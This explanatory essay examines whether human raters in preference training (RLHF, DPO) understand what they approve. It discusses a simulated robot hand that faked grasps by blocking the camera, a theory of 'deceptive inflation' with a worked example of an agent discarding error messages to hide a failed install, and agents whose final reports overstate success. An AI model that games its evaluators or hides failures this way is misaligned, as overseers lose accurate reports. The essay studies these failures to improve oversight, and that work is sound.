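# Whether human raters understand the outputs they approve in preference training

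## How raters' approval trains a model, and what understanding an output requires

Preference training is a stage of building a language model in which developers adjust it toward outputs that people approve. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022 and which became famous with ChatGPT at the end of that year. Companies pay raters (called labelers, annotators or evaluators in many papers) to read a request, compare two or more outputs a model produced for it, and mark the best one. Developers collect these choices in bulk and use them to adjust the model.

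Preference training works as intended only if raters understand outputs well enough to tell good ones from those that merely look good. This is much harder for a long program or a piece of medical advice than for a two-line reply, and showing raters more information does not guarantee that they will understand it.

### From a rater's choice to a changed model

RLHF starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers give it a prompt and generate two answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random or because they come from two different models. A rater then chooses the answer they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma".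 The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advises the user to check a recent source because political positions change. The user preferred the second answer.

Training on such a pair uses the prompt, the two answers and the fact that the second one won, but not the rater's reason for choosing it. A rater who follows South African politics would pick the second answer because it is right, while one who doesn't might pick it because it is longer and more polite, and both would leave the same record. The strength of the preference is usually discarded too, so a guess counts as much as a certain choice. Anthropic's early raters marked their choices on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert (2025), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers reduced the scale to a win or loss before training on it, as others have done since.

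The next step turns these choices into a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs raters would approve. Developers usually build it from a copy of the language model, with the last layer replaced so that it produces a single number, the score r, for any prompt and answer. They fit the scores with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

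P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

If 70% of raters prefer A, the difference d between the two scores must equal the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, which is about 0.85. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit, and so do scores of 10.85 and 10, because the formula uses only the difference. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and comparison data alone is not enough to tell whether both answers were good or both were bad. Lambert notes that training can proceed even on pairs in which both answers are wrong.

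Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). If seven raters in ten chose A, that average is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. No step checks whether an answer is correct, so if A is a wrong answer that seven raters in ten found convincing, it still gets the higher score.

Raters who can't tell which answer is right do less harm to preference training when they guess at random than when they share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. Suppose four in ten raters can tell which of two answers is right. If the other six guess at random, the right answer gets 70% of the votes on average, and the reward model scores it 0.85 higher than the wrong one. That gap is smaller than it should be, but it favors the right answer, and more ratings make the estimate more reliable. If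 the other six all choose the longer answer and it is wrong, the right answer gets only 40% of the votes and scores about 0.4 lower. More ratings of the same kind then reinforce the mistake.

In the last step, optimization, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues write the goal as the expected score minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the starting model. The penalty is included because optimization may produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model instead of better answers. It limits how far flawed scores can change the model but doesn't correct them. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model directly on the chosen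 and rejected answers. Raters do the same task in both methods, so their misunderstandings enter DPO just as easily.

### How much still rests on human preferences

In 2022 the steps above were most of what a developer did to a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. They are now one part of that work. Developers also reward models for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. Lambert's September 2026 edition describes several published recipes that show this shift. Tülu 3, a 2024 open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the large reinforcement learning stage used reasoning problems. Reward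 models for general preferences were added only at the end, alongside more reasoning problems, to refine the result. In several later recipes, including those for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers train specialist models separately and then merge their skills into one model.

None of this yields a percentage, because the companies behind the leading models do not publish full details of their training. A count of preference pairs would not settle the matter either, because the preferences no longer always come from people. UltraFeedback, a dataset widely used by open developers for DPO, contains preferences that an AI model supplied. Lambert dates this change to GPT-4-class models, which he considers far more consistent than earlier models at scoring text. AI feedback is also much cheaper than human feedback. Lambert's example of a small contract for human preference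 data costs about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks.

Another substitute is the rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. Rubrics often still depend on raters, whose preferences shape the criteria at an earlier stage. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system with one part that writes rubrics and another that applies them. The researchers train both parts to agree with recorded preferences between pairs of answers, because the domains they study have no ground truth to check against. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) also derives its criteria from human preferences, for long research reports.

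Other designs remove people from the grading. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several frontier models score each answer against a rubric, keeps the median score for each criterion, and trains a smaller grader to reproduce it. The median removes one model's occasional error, but not an error that most of the models share. The same problem arises with six raters who all like long answers.

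So raters probably account for a smaller part of the training signal than they did in 2022. They now mostly judge answers that programs cannot check, where their mistakes are also hardest for anyone else to notice.

### What a rater has to grasp

When a user asks how much of a medicine to give a child, a rater judging the answer needs to understand the request, including that the patient is a child. The rater also needs to understand what the answer recommends, down to the units and the interval between doses. If the output is a program, the rater needs to know what the code does when it runs, which can be quite different from what its comments describe. The rater then has to judge whether the output is correct and know what standard to apply, for instance whether a correct but curt answer should rank above a kinder one that refers the user to a pharmacist without giving a figure.

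A person can manage any one of these and fail at the others. A pharmacist who skims the request may approve a dose that is right for an adult without noticing that the patient is a child. Instructions are supposed to supply the standard, but they often leave it open. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne (2026) objects in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that raters could not tell from this whether to follow company policy, their own sense of those words, or the views of the wider community. He suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters so often disagree.

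*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets a target for the oversight of very capable systems that can serve as an upper limit on understanding. The feedback should be as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons the AI produced its output and could reflect without limit on the right verdict. No actual rater meets that description, but its two conditions, together with the paper's examples, help to separate the ways in which real raters fall short.

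A rater can lack the expertise, time or information needed to understand an output. An ordinary person judging a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, can see the whole board and take all afternoon, and still have no idea whether the move is good. An expert lawyer may have the knowledge to check a contract of several thousand pages, but would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted. Sometimes a rater has enough expertise and time but lacks the information that would settle the question, such as the article behind a summary, the result of running the code, or the considerations that led the model to its answer.

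The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one problem does not work for another. Another hour will not help the novice at Go, and another thousand pages of supporting documents will make the lawyer's task harder. Disclosure, which means giving information to a rater, directly remedies only a lack of information.

Some evidence for this comes from experiments on debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Many of these experiments artificially create a gap between the debaters and the judge by asking the judge about a story but showing only short quotations from it. Shah and colleagues point out that hiding the text doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, so the setup is a poor model of a judge who can read everything but not understand it. They also report that when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried tasks without hidden information, using a weaker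 AI model as the judge, debate did no significantly better than asking the judge directly. Because the judges were not people, this result is limited evidence about human raters, but it fits the idea that supplying arguments helps most when the judge lacks information.

Raters who fall short in any of these ways still have to choose an output. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters who struggle to evaluate the content, or who are tired or indifferent, may fall back on the rule that longer is better. Reward models do show a bias toward length, but Shah and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since raters may simply value informative answers, which tend to be longer. If tired raters do add to the bias, more data won't remove their effect, because they share the same habit.

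### Disclosure is not understanding

Medical ethics has dealt with a similar gap in informed consent for decades. The Belmont Report, which a United States national commission published in 1979 to set principles for research on human subjects, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Information covers what researchers must tell people, such as the study's purpose and risks. Comprehension is separate because someone can receive all of this too fast, or in too disorganized a form, to make use of it. The commission made researchers responsible for finding out whether subjects had understood, and suggested that a spoken or written test might sometimes be suitable.

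Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp took the analysis further in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) by separating two senses of informed consent. The first is an autonomous authorization, which a person can give only with a substantial understanding of what they are agreeing to. The second is consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or a court, which tend to focus on what the doctor disclosed and whether the patient signed. A patient can sign a complete and accurate form without having authorized anything in the first sense. A surgeon who needs an operation she performs every week can authorize it with little disclosure, because she already understands it.

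Similarly, a company that shows its raters the sources for each claim, or a model's account of its reasoning, has disclosed information that the raters may not have understood. Checking whether they understood it requires observing them, for example by having them restate it in their own words. Disclosure can even do harm. Shah and colleagues warn of over-reliance, where a rater who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation simply defers to the AI assistant that produced them. They add that some of the grounds for an AI system's output may be impossible to put into words, because they come from statistical patterns across a great deal of data. In such cases, the company could not adequately disclose those grounds to its raters.

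Rating differs from a patient's consent, however, in why understanding matters. A patient has a right to decide about his own body, even if he decides badly, but the decision is not really his unless he understands it. A rater has no such stake in the output. The rater supplies a training signal, and a bad one affects the people who use the model later. The developer needs correct verdicts, and a rater who understands the output gives them more reliably than one who guesses.

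This makes the rater's task harder than the patient's in one respect. A patient may reasonably trust the surgeon that the operation works, so he understands enough to consent if he grasps what she told him. A rater is asked to check the model's claims rather than trust them, so understanding the text is only part of what he needs.

### What the rater is there to do

How much a rater must understand also depends on why developers collect the rater's opinion. Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate. He does not rank them by how much understanding they require, but how much each requires follows fairly directly from his descriptions.

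In the role of extension, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every output. A good verdict is one the designers would have given, and they may overrule any other. The rater must therefore understand the designers' wishes well enough to apply them to new cases. Even in this role, raters who judge factual answers must be able to check facts, because designers presumably want dosages, for example, to be correct. Coyne allows that designers who want to track an outside standard should choose raters for their ability to track it.

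Raters can also serve as evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as the right dose, they need relevant knowledge, which makes this the most demanding case. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that adding raters can compensate for weak individual judgment, because a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided that each is right more often than not and that they judge independently. But if a shared shortcut leaves most raters worse than chance, the same mathematics makes a large majority more reliably wrong. Evidence about a community's views is much easier to supply. To learn whether people find a song lyric offensive, a developer can ask a representative group, whose members need no special qualifications. They do have to understand the lyric, since someone who misses its irony is reacting to a meaning it doesn't have.

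In the remaining role, authority, raters act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", whose verdicts count because its members are a random or representative selection of the public. His example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Although the election had a definite winner, this is a question about how the system ought to behave. The analogy with consent fits this role better than the others, because the raters decide by right and need to understand what they are deciding for the decision to be theirs. A developer who wants better evidence can hire specialists, but replacing members of a representative panel with specialists would destroy the basis of its authority, so if the members do not understand the question, someone has to explain it to them.

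These differences also affect how raters should be checked. If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, it makes sense to compare their verdicts with the designers' own. Agreement among raters is a sensible measure when they are judging facts or what the designers want, but a poor one when they are meant to represent the opinions of a divided public.

A skeptic could reply that raters' understanding matters less than it seems. Lambert describes preference training as "largely about *style*", and if programs now check the mathematics and the code, perhaps raters are left with questions of taste and tone, which need little understanding. This objection has some merit. In one of Lambert's examples, a user who panics about a presentation the next day gets either a brusque reply or a sympathetic one. Anybody who can read the two replies can say which is more pleasant, and Coyne himself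 assigns questions of tone mainly to extension, since there is no fact for the rater to get wrong.

Answers that differ in style usually differ in content too. Another of Lambert's pairs answers a question about sleeping better. The plain version is a single sentence, while the richer one has headings and lists, as preference training tends to produce. The richer version also makes claims that the plain one lacks, for example that five to ten minutes of morning light help to set the body's clock. A rater who chooses it for its layout also approves the advice about morning light, whether or not that advice is sound. Lambert rejects the view that preference training is only about "vibes".

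To address this, Coyne proposes that developers collect separate verdicts on tone, offensiveness and factual accuracy, from different people under different instructions, instead of asking which answer is better overall. The sleep answer could then win on presentation, while someone with medical knowledge judged the rest. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much accuracy should weigh against warmth when the two conflict, which Coyne acknowledges he leaves open.

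## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball (2017)

In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind announced that they had trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method, an early form of the training that OpenAI later used on language models. The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also mentions a failure that the paper leaves out. A robot hand that had to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that on video it only appeared to have a grip. (OpenAI does not name the object, but later retellings make it a ball.)

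The raters lacked the information to judge the grasp, because a flat picture from a single angle did not show how far the hand was from the ball. They needed no expertise, since anyone can recognize a hand holding a ball. This makes the hand a simpler case than misleading text, which a rater could in principle check.

### What the raters saw

OpenAI gives the hand only a few sentences, but Christiano and colleagues describe in detail how raters worked on the other tasks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could pick a clip, call a tie or click "can't tell". The researchers excluded the "can't tell" pairs from the data.

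Christiano and colleagues had given some thought to what raters would understand and what they could see. They asked raters of Atari games to play the game for five minutes first, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about. They also removed the standard robot tasks' penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints), because torques are not directly visible on video.

These precautions would not have exposed the false grasp. The instructions included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", but a rater who mistakes a hand overlapping the ball for one gripping it believes they have witnessed a grasp. The "can't tell" button likewise only helps raters who know they can't tell.

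OpenAI does not explain how the hand ended up in front of the ball, but the training method suggests a process that requires no plan to deceive anyone. The hand starts by moving at random, and in some clips it happens to pass in front of the ball. Raters prefer those clips because they look closer to a grasp, so training makes the movement more common. Covering the ball is probably easier than gripping it, so the hand would reach a high score that way before it learned to grip.

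New comparisons during training can correct some mistakes of this kind. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, their agent for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Raters who see such a volley can mark it down, but further comparisons don't help when the robot hand is in front of the ball, because raters make the same mistake as before and reinforce it.

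The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth. OpenAI reports that this addressed the problem but gives no figures. Disclosure should work well in this case, because the raters already knew how to use the information they had been missing. The fix still depended on a researcher noticing the trick, which is easier in a simulation, where one can look at the scene from another side.

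### Training on what the rater believes

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory of this kind of failure. It arises under what they call partial observability, where the rater sees only part of what happened. Their main concern is AI assistants that browse the web or operate software in the background, while the user sees only some of the results and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.

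In their model, an agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its actions. One run of the agent is a sequence of states s, and its return G(s) is the total reward the run deserves by the rater's own values. The rater does not see s, only some observations o, such as a video or a log file. From these the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which assigns a probability to each run that might have happened. The rater then scores what they saw by averaging over those possibilities:

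believed return of o = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s).

The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, with believed returns as the scores, so they carry information only about believed returns. Lang and colleagues consider the case where a given run always produces the same observations, although different runs may look alike. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns G_obs(s), the return the rater believes run s earned, given its observations. Optimization therefore favors the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, over the policy with the highest average true return, J. The result also covers DPO.

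A rater can be wrong about a run in either direction. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its believed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the believed one, or zero. In symbols,

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

A policy's two errors are the averages of each error over its runs. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, using the truly best policy as the reference.

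- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs. It looks better to the rater, and the rater overrates it more.
- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower J. It gives the rater a fairer picture of its work at the expense of the work itself.

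The researchers borrow a definition of deception that does not require intent. A system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. To illustrate overjustification, they describe a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the remaining time to discuss what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour on last week's work. This leaves the advisor better informed but makes the meeting less useful.

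The theorem connecting these definitions applies to a truly best policy that does not have the highest J_obs and a policy that has the highest J_obs but is not truly best. Relative to the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because, for any policy, J_obs equals J plus the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The second policy, which training selects, has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the first, so the difference between its two errors must be larger. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

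The theorem does not predict how often training goes wrong or how badly. It also assumes a rater who calculates expected returns consistently, which real people do not. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

One of the paper's examples shows how suspicious a rater has to be before an agent no longer benefits from hiding a failure. The agent has to install graphics card drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater reads only a log of the output. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log.

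The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA successfully. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, plus a penalty r if it hides the failure. The return is therefore 1 − 5 = −4 for an open failure, −4 − r for a hidden failure, and 1 if the agent stops after the drivers. The last two cases produce the same log, which shows only the driver installation.

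Let p be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. The believed return is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r), which simplifies to 1 − p(5 + r). Hiding a failure beats admitting it whenever this is greater than −4, that is, whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r).

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure gives the log −3.8 because of the remaining 20% doubt. That is higher than the −4 for an honest error message, although the hidden failure deserves −5. When the installation succeeds, hiding errors changes neither the log nor the return. If the installation is worth attempting, training therefore selects the policy that discards error messages, which is deceptive inflation.

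More suspicion would solve this problem but can cause another. In the paper's companion example, the agent installs the programming language Python for 1 point and then NumPy, a package for it, for 5 more. A quiet installation of NumPy logs only errors, so a silent log may mean that it succeeded or that the agent never tried. The agent can instead produce a long log that proves success, but the rater dislikes long logs. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time and a long log loses the agent 1 point. By the paper's formula, if the rater thinks there is less than a 70% chance that a silent log means NumPy was installed, the agent learns to produce the long log, a failure called overjustification. If the rater thinks the chance is higher, the agent learns to skip NumPy and get credit for the silent log. The rater wants a quiet installation, but the agent doesn't learn to do that at any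 level of trust, because a quiet attempt occasionally produces a visible error and skipping never does.

Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents on both examples, using a synthetic rater instead of a person. The agents changed their behavior at the predicted threshold in the CUDA example and, with four exceptions, in the NumPy example. These experiments test the mathematics but don't show how suspicious real raters are.

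### Two ways to train the hand

The same reasoning applies to the robot hand. Suppose policy A grasps the ball in 6 of 10 trials and appears to grasp it only in those 6. Policy B grasps it in 1 trial but appears to grasp it in 9, including the 1 real grasp. A real grasp is worth 1 point, and anything else is worth nothing.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Real grasps in 10 trials | 6 | 1 |
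| Apparent grasps in 10 trials | 6 | 9 |
| Score from a trusting rater | 6 | 9 |
| Score if the rater discounts all apparent grasps equally | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Score if the rater knows each policy's own rate | 6 | 1 |

A trusting rater rewards B. If researchers draw one clip at random from each policy, only B's clip appears to show a grasp in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs, and only A's does in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. In the rest, the clips look equally good. The rater therefore prefers B in six out of seven of the pairs where the clips differ. In the theory's terms, choosing B is deceptive inflation, because B has an average overestimation error of 0.8 per trial and A has none.

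Now suppose the rater learns that only 7 of the two policies' 15 apparent grasps were real, and so counts each apparent grasp as 7/15 of a point. B still wins, 4.2 to 2.8, because the discount reduces both scores by the same proportion. A rater who knows exactly how often the videos mislead overall, but not which policy made which clip, therefore still trains the hand to fake grasps.

A tougher rater might penalize fakes. If the penalty for a fake equals the reward for a real grasp, an apparent grasp is worth 7/15 − 8/15, or slightly less than zero, and A now scores higher than B. But a hand that never goes near the ball scores higher than both, because the rater's suspicion also lowers the scores of A's real grasps.

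A rater can score the two policies correctly by using a separate rate of real grasps for each. All 6 of A's apparent grasps are real, but only 1 of B's 9 is, so the scores are 6 and 1. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the rater knows the exact policy behind a run and reasons perfectly about it, J_obs equals J and the problem disappears. They call this case unrealistic and point out that such a rater could give correct feedback without observing anything. The policy also keeps changing during training, so a rate measured for an earlier version may no longer hold.

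The white lines avoid this difficulty by changing what the rater sees. A rater then only needs to recognize some of the fakes, without knowing which policy made each clip. If raters spot 4 of B's 8 fake grasps, B's score drops to 5 and A wins. This assumes that the hand does not later learn a trick that works despite the lines.

### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

When the rater can't be given a better view, the developer might still be able to correct for the rater's mistake afterwards. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the robot hand. A rater sees the hand in front of the ball, believes it has grasped the ball, and gives it a point. Ordinary training treats the point as a reward for what the hand actually did. A designer who knows what the rater believed can treat it as a reward for grasping instead, and train the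 hand to grasp.

The 2024 theory already contained a version of this correction, but it described a belief as a set of probabilities over every possible run, which nobody has in their head. Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball or how scary a story is. Each feature has a value to the rater, and two sums connect the values to the feedback:

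rater's score = sum over features of (how strongly the rater believes the feature is present) × (its value)

true return = sum over features of (how strongly the feature is actually present) × (its value).

The designer uses the first sum to work out the values from the rater's scores, then puts those values into the second sum. The designer must already know everything else: which features the rater cares about, how strongly each one is present in every run, and what the rater believes on seeing each observation.

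In a simulation, the designer could check whether the hand holds the ball, but could then reward real grasps directly, without raters. The method is more useful when the designer can detect the features but does not know how much people value them.

Even with all this knowledge, the true return sometimes cannot be recovered. Lang and Forré give the example of a rater who judges code by whether it works, how simple it is, and whether it has syntax errors or security vulnerabilities. Only one of the four pieces of code the rater scores has a vulnerability, and the rater misses it. Since the rater never believes that a vulnerability is present, the scores would be the same whether the rater hated vulnerabilities or loved them, so a return function that rewards vulnerable code fits the feedback perfectly.

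One more example fixes this. Suppose the rater scores a fifth piece of code that also works but has a vulnerability the rater notices. To the rater, it differs from the misjudged piece only in that vulnerability, so the difference between the two scores gives the value of a vulnerability. The designer can then correct the misjudged piece's score, even though the rater never finds its flaw. More generally, this correction is possible if the designer can write the features of every run as a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw in various observations. Raters can therefore miss many faults, provided they sometimes catch each kind and the designer knows when they did.

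The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded an error, so only the average value of these two cases can be inferred from the rater's scores. Even a designer who knows the rater's beliefs exactly cannot rule out that the rater prefers the version that hides errors. When Lang and colleagues accounted for the synthetic rater's beliefs in training, they found the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed. The fourth was a CUDA case with this ambiguity. One of the three successes was also ambiguous in theory, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

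Assumptions about what raters value can sometimes resolve ambiguity in their feedback. Lang and Forré imagine a hand that has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, while the rater looks from below and cannot see the height of the hand or the button. The rater might value a missed press in one position and dislike it equally in the mirror-image position. The feedback alone cannot rule this out, because the two effects cancel out. If the designer assumes that mirror-image positions are worth the same, the feedback has only one possible interpretation.

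No designer will have an exact model of a rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered returns when no ambiguity remains. Lang and Forré show that the designer's model can use different features from the rater's, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model to describe what happened, and a second version of the model to simulate what the rater took in. This second version might be an earlier training checkpoint or the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this simulation the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it.

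### Raters who see only the agent's report

In the 2024 theory, what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. The agent can change that state, as the hand did by moving in front of the ball, but it cannot tell the rater what happened. Lang and colleagues mention this limit, and imagine an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that the money is growing. AI agents now routinely do long computer tasks and finish with a message about what they did. A rater who reads only that message has even weaker evidence than one who watched the hand, because the agent wrote the message.

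Recent benchmarks give some idea of how much such a message can leave out. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in business software, such as customer support and payments, and checks both the final reply and the actions behind it. For four systems the researchers examined, grading only the reply overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. The best system's replies passed 92.3% of the time, but no system passed the check on its actions in more than 89.8% of the tasks where that check applied. These figures involve no human raters, who might approve smooth replies more or less often than the scoring rule passes them.

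Showing the whole record would help, but raters would have to read it. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of long computer tasks, notes that reviewing long runs takes even experienced people a lot of work. It describes a drawing task in which the agent gets a shape wrong early, then recolors and exports it as requested. Everything after the mistake looks fine, so a judge who does not check the shape will probably pass the run.

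AI judges can make mistakes even when they have access to the record. *OSReward* (2026) compares such judges with human verdicts on computer tasks, and several of the judges accepted a run that the human label marks as a failure. In another case, the agent's narration outweighed the evidence in the terminal, where the command the task required never appeared. These individual cases don't show how often such errors happen, but they suggest that a confident account can mislead a judge who has the means to check it.

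*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) deals with this by an explicit rule.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* tells its AI judge not to count a claim made only in the agent's final message unless a screenshot, action or tool output supports it. Human raters could follow the same rule, but only if they had the record of the agent's work and time to search it.

A developer who cannot afford to do that for every run could do it for some. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive judgments based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. If reviewers checked a sample of runs from each new version of a model, they would learn how often that version's reports are true. The rater of the two robot hands needed a separate rate of this kind.

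## Screening and testing the labelers of OpenAI's early preference-trained models (2020 to 2022)

The raters of the robot hand could not see it clearly. Raters of text can usually see all of it, but they may still misread it, skim it or apply the wrong standard. In three projects between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI's researchers tried to prevent these problems by selecting, training and monitoring their raters, whom they called labelers.

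### Summaries of Reddit posts (2020)

Several of these researchers had already run into trouble with labelers in 2019, when they trained a model to summarize text. The labelers rated the model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor. Labelers tended to prefer summaries that copied from the original text.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to compare pairs of summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. Each summary was a few dozen words long at most. The researchers used only forums that the general public could follow, so labelers needed no special expertise. Labelers mainly had to learn the researchers' standard, because the stated goal was a model whose summaries were as good as possible "according to our judgments".

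To set that standard, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early labelers, and wrote the instructions. New recruits came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. They completed paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only recruits who met minimum thresholds for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on.

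Labelers also had to read each summary before they saw the post and write down what they took it to mean. Stiennon and colleagues used these "naive interpretations" to expose ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post might miss. The notes could also be used to check whether a labeler had understood the summary.

Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10 to 20% of each labeler's items came from a shared pool so the researchers could measure agreement. They showed labelers their disagreements, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. To detect gradual changes in standards, they kept adding comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model. The share of labelers who preferred each kind stayed roughly constant. The training set of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, which implies an average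 of at least about two minutes per comparison.

On the comparisons that researchers had judged most often, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Given the margins of error, the difference could be due to chance. Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

Labelers could disagree even if they all understood the texts. In one difficult case, a bride-to-be without a mother in her life wrote that she was worried about crying while trying on wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law. One summary covered more of her post but included the false claim that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and causing offense. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

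### WebGPT's citations (2021)

A year later OpenAI gave labelers a task that did seem to require expertise. WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, searched the web and wrote paragraph-length answers to questions, most of them from Reddit users. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) considered it too difficult and subjective to have labelers research whether such answers were true. They had the model do part of this research by copying passages from web pages as it browsed and citing them in its answers.

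Labelers then judged whether each claim was "supported", meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. The full procedure was as follows:

1. Read the question and flag it if it makes no sense.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark each claim for how well the references support it and how relevant it is.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
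6. Compare the answers on unsupported claims, useful information and coherence.
7. Give a final verdict on which answer is more useful overall.

A labeler who knows no chemistry can often tell whether a quoted passage makes the same claim as the answer. The citations therefore replace a question that requires expertise with one that mostly requires careful reading. Nakano and colleagues could also specify the procedure for checking citations more exactly, so they expected labelers to agree more often.

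The 56 contractors came from Upwork and a labeling company, Surge AI, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. They received a video and a detailed manual, then completed a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every labeler. Labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. A comparison took about ten minutes on average.

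For most of the project, the researchers required labelers to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, labelers could give a final verdict without marking any claims. Training used only the final verdict in both cases.

The citations carried a more serious risk, because the model chose them. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that labelers will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. As with the robot hand, training can make an output look better to the rater without making it better. Suppose nine studies find that a supplement does nothing and one finds that it works. An answer that recommends the supplement and quotes the favorable study contains no unsupported claim. A labeler would have to search for the other nine to discover the problem, and the citations were meant to make such searches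 unnecessary.

WebGPT tended to accept a question's assumptions. When a test question asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues cited this as an example of an answer that relied on very unreliable sources. They also found that labelers struggled to spot subtle fabrications, and that citations made answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on them too much. As a remedy, they suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

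### InstructGPT's screening test (2022)

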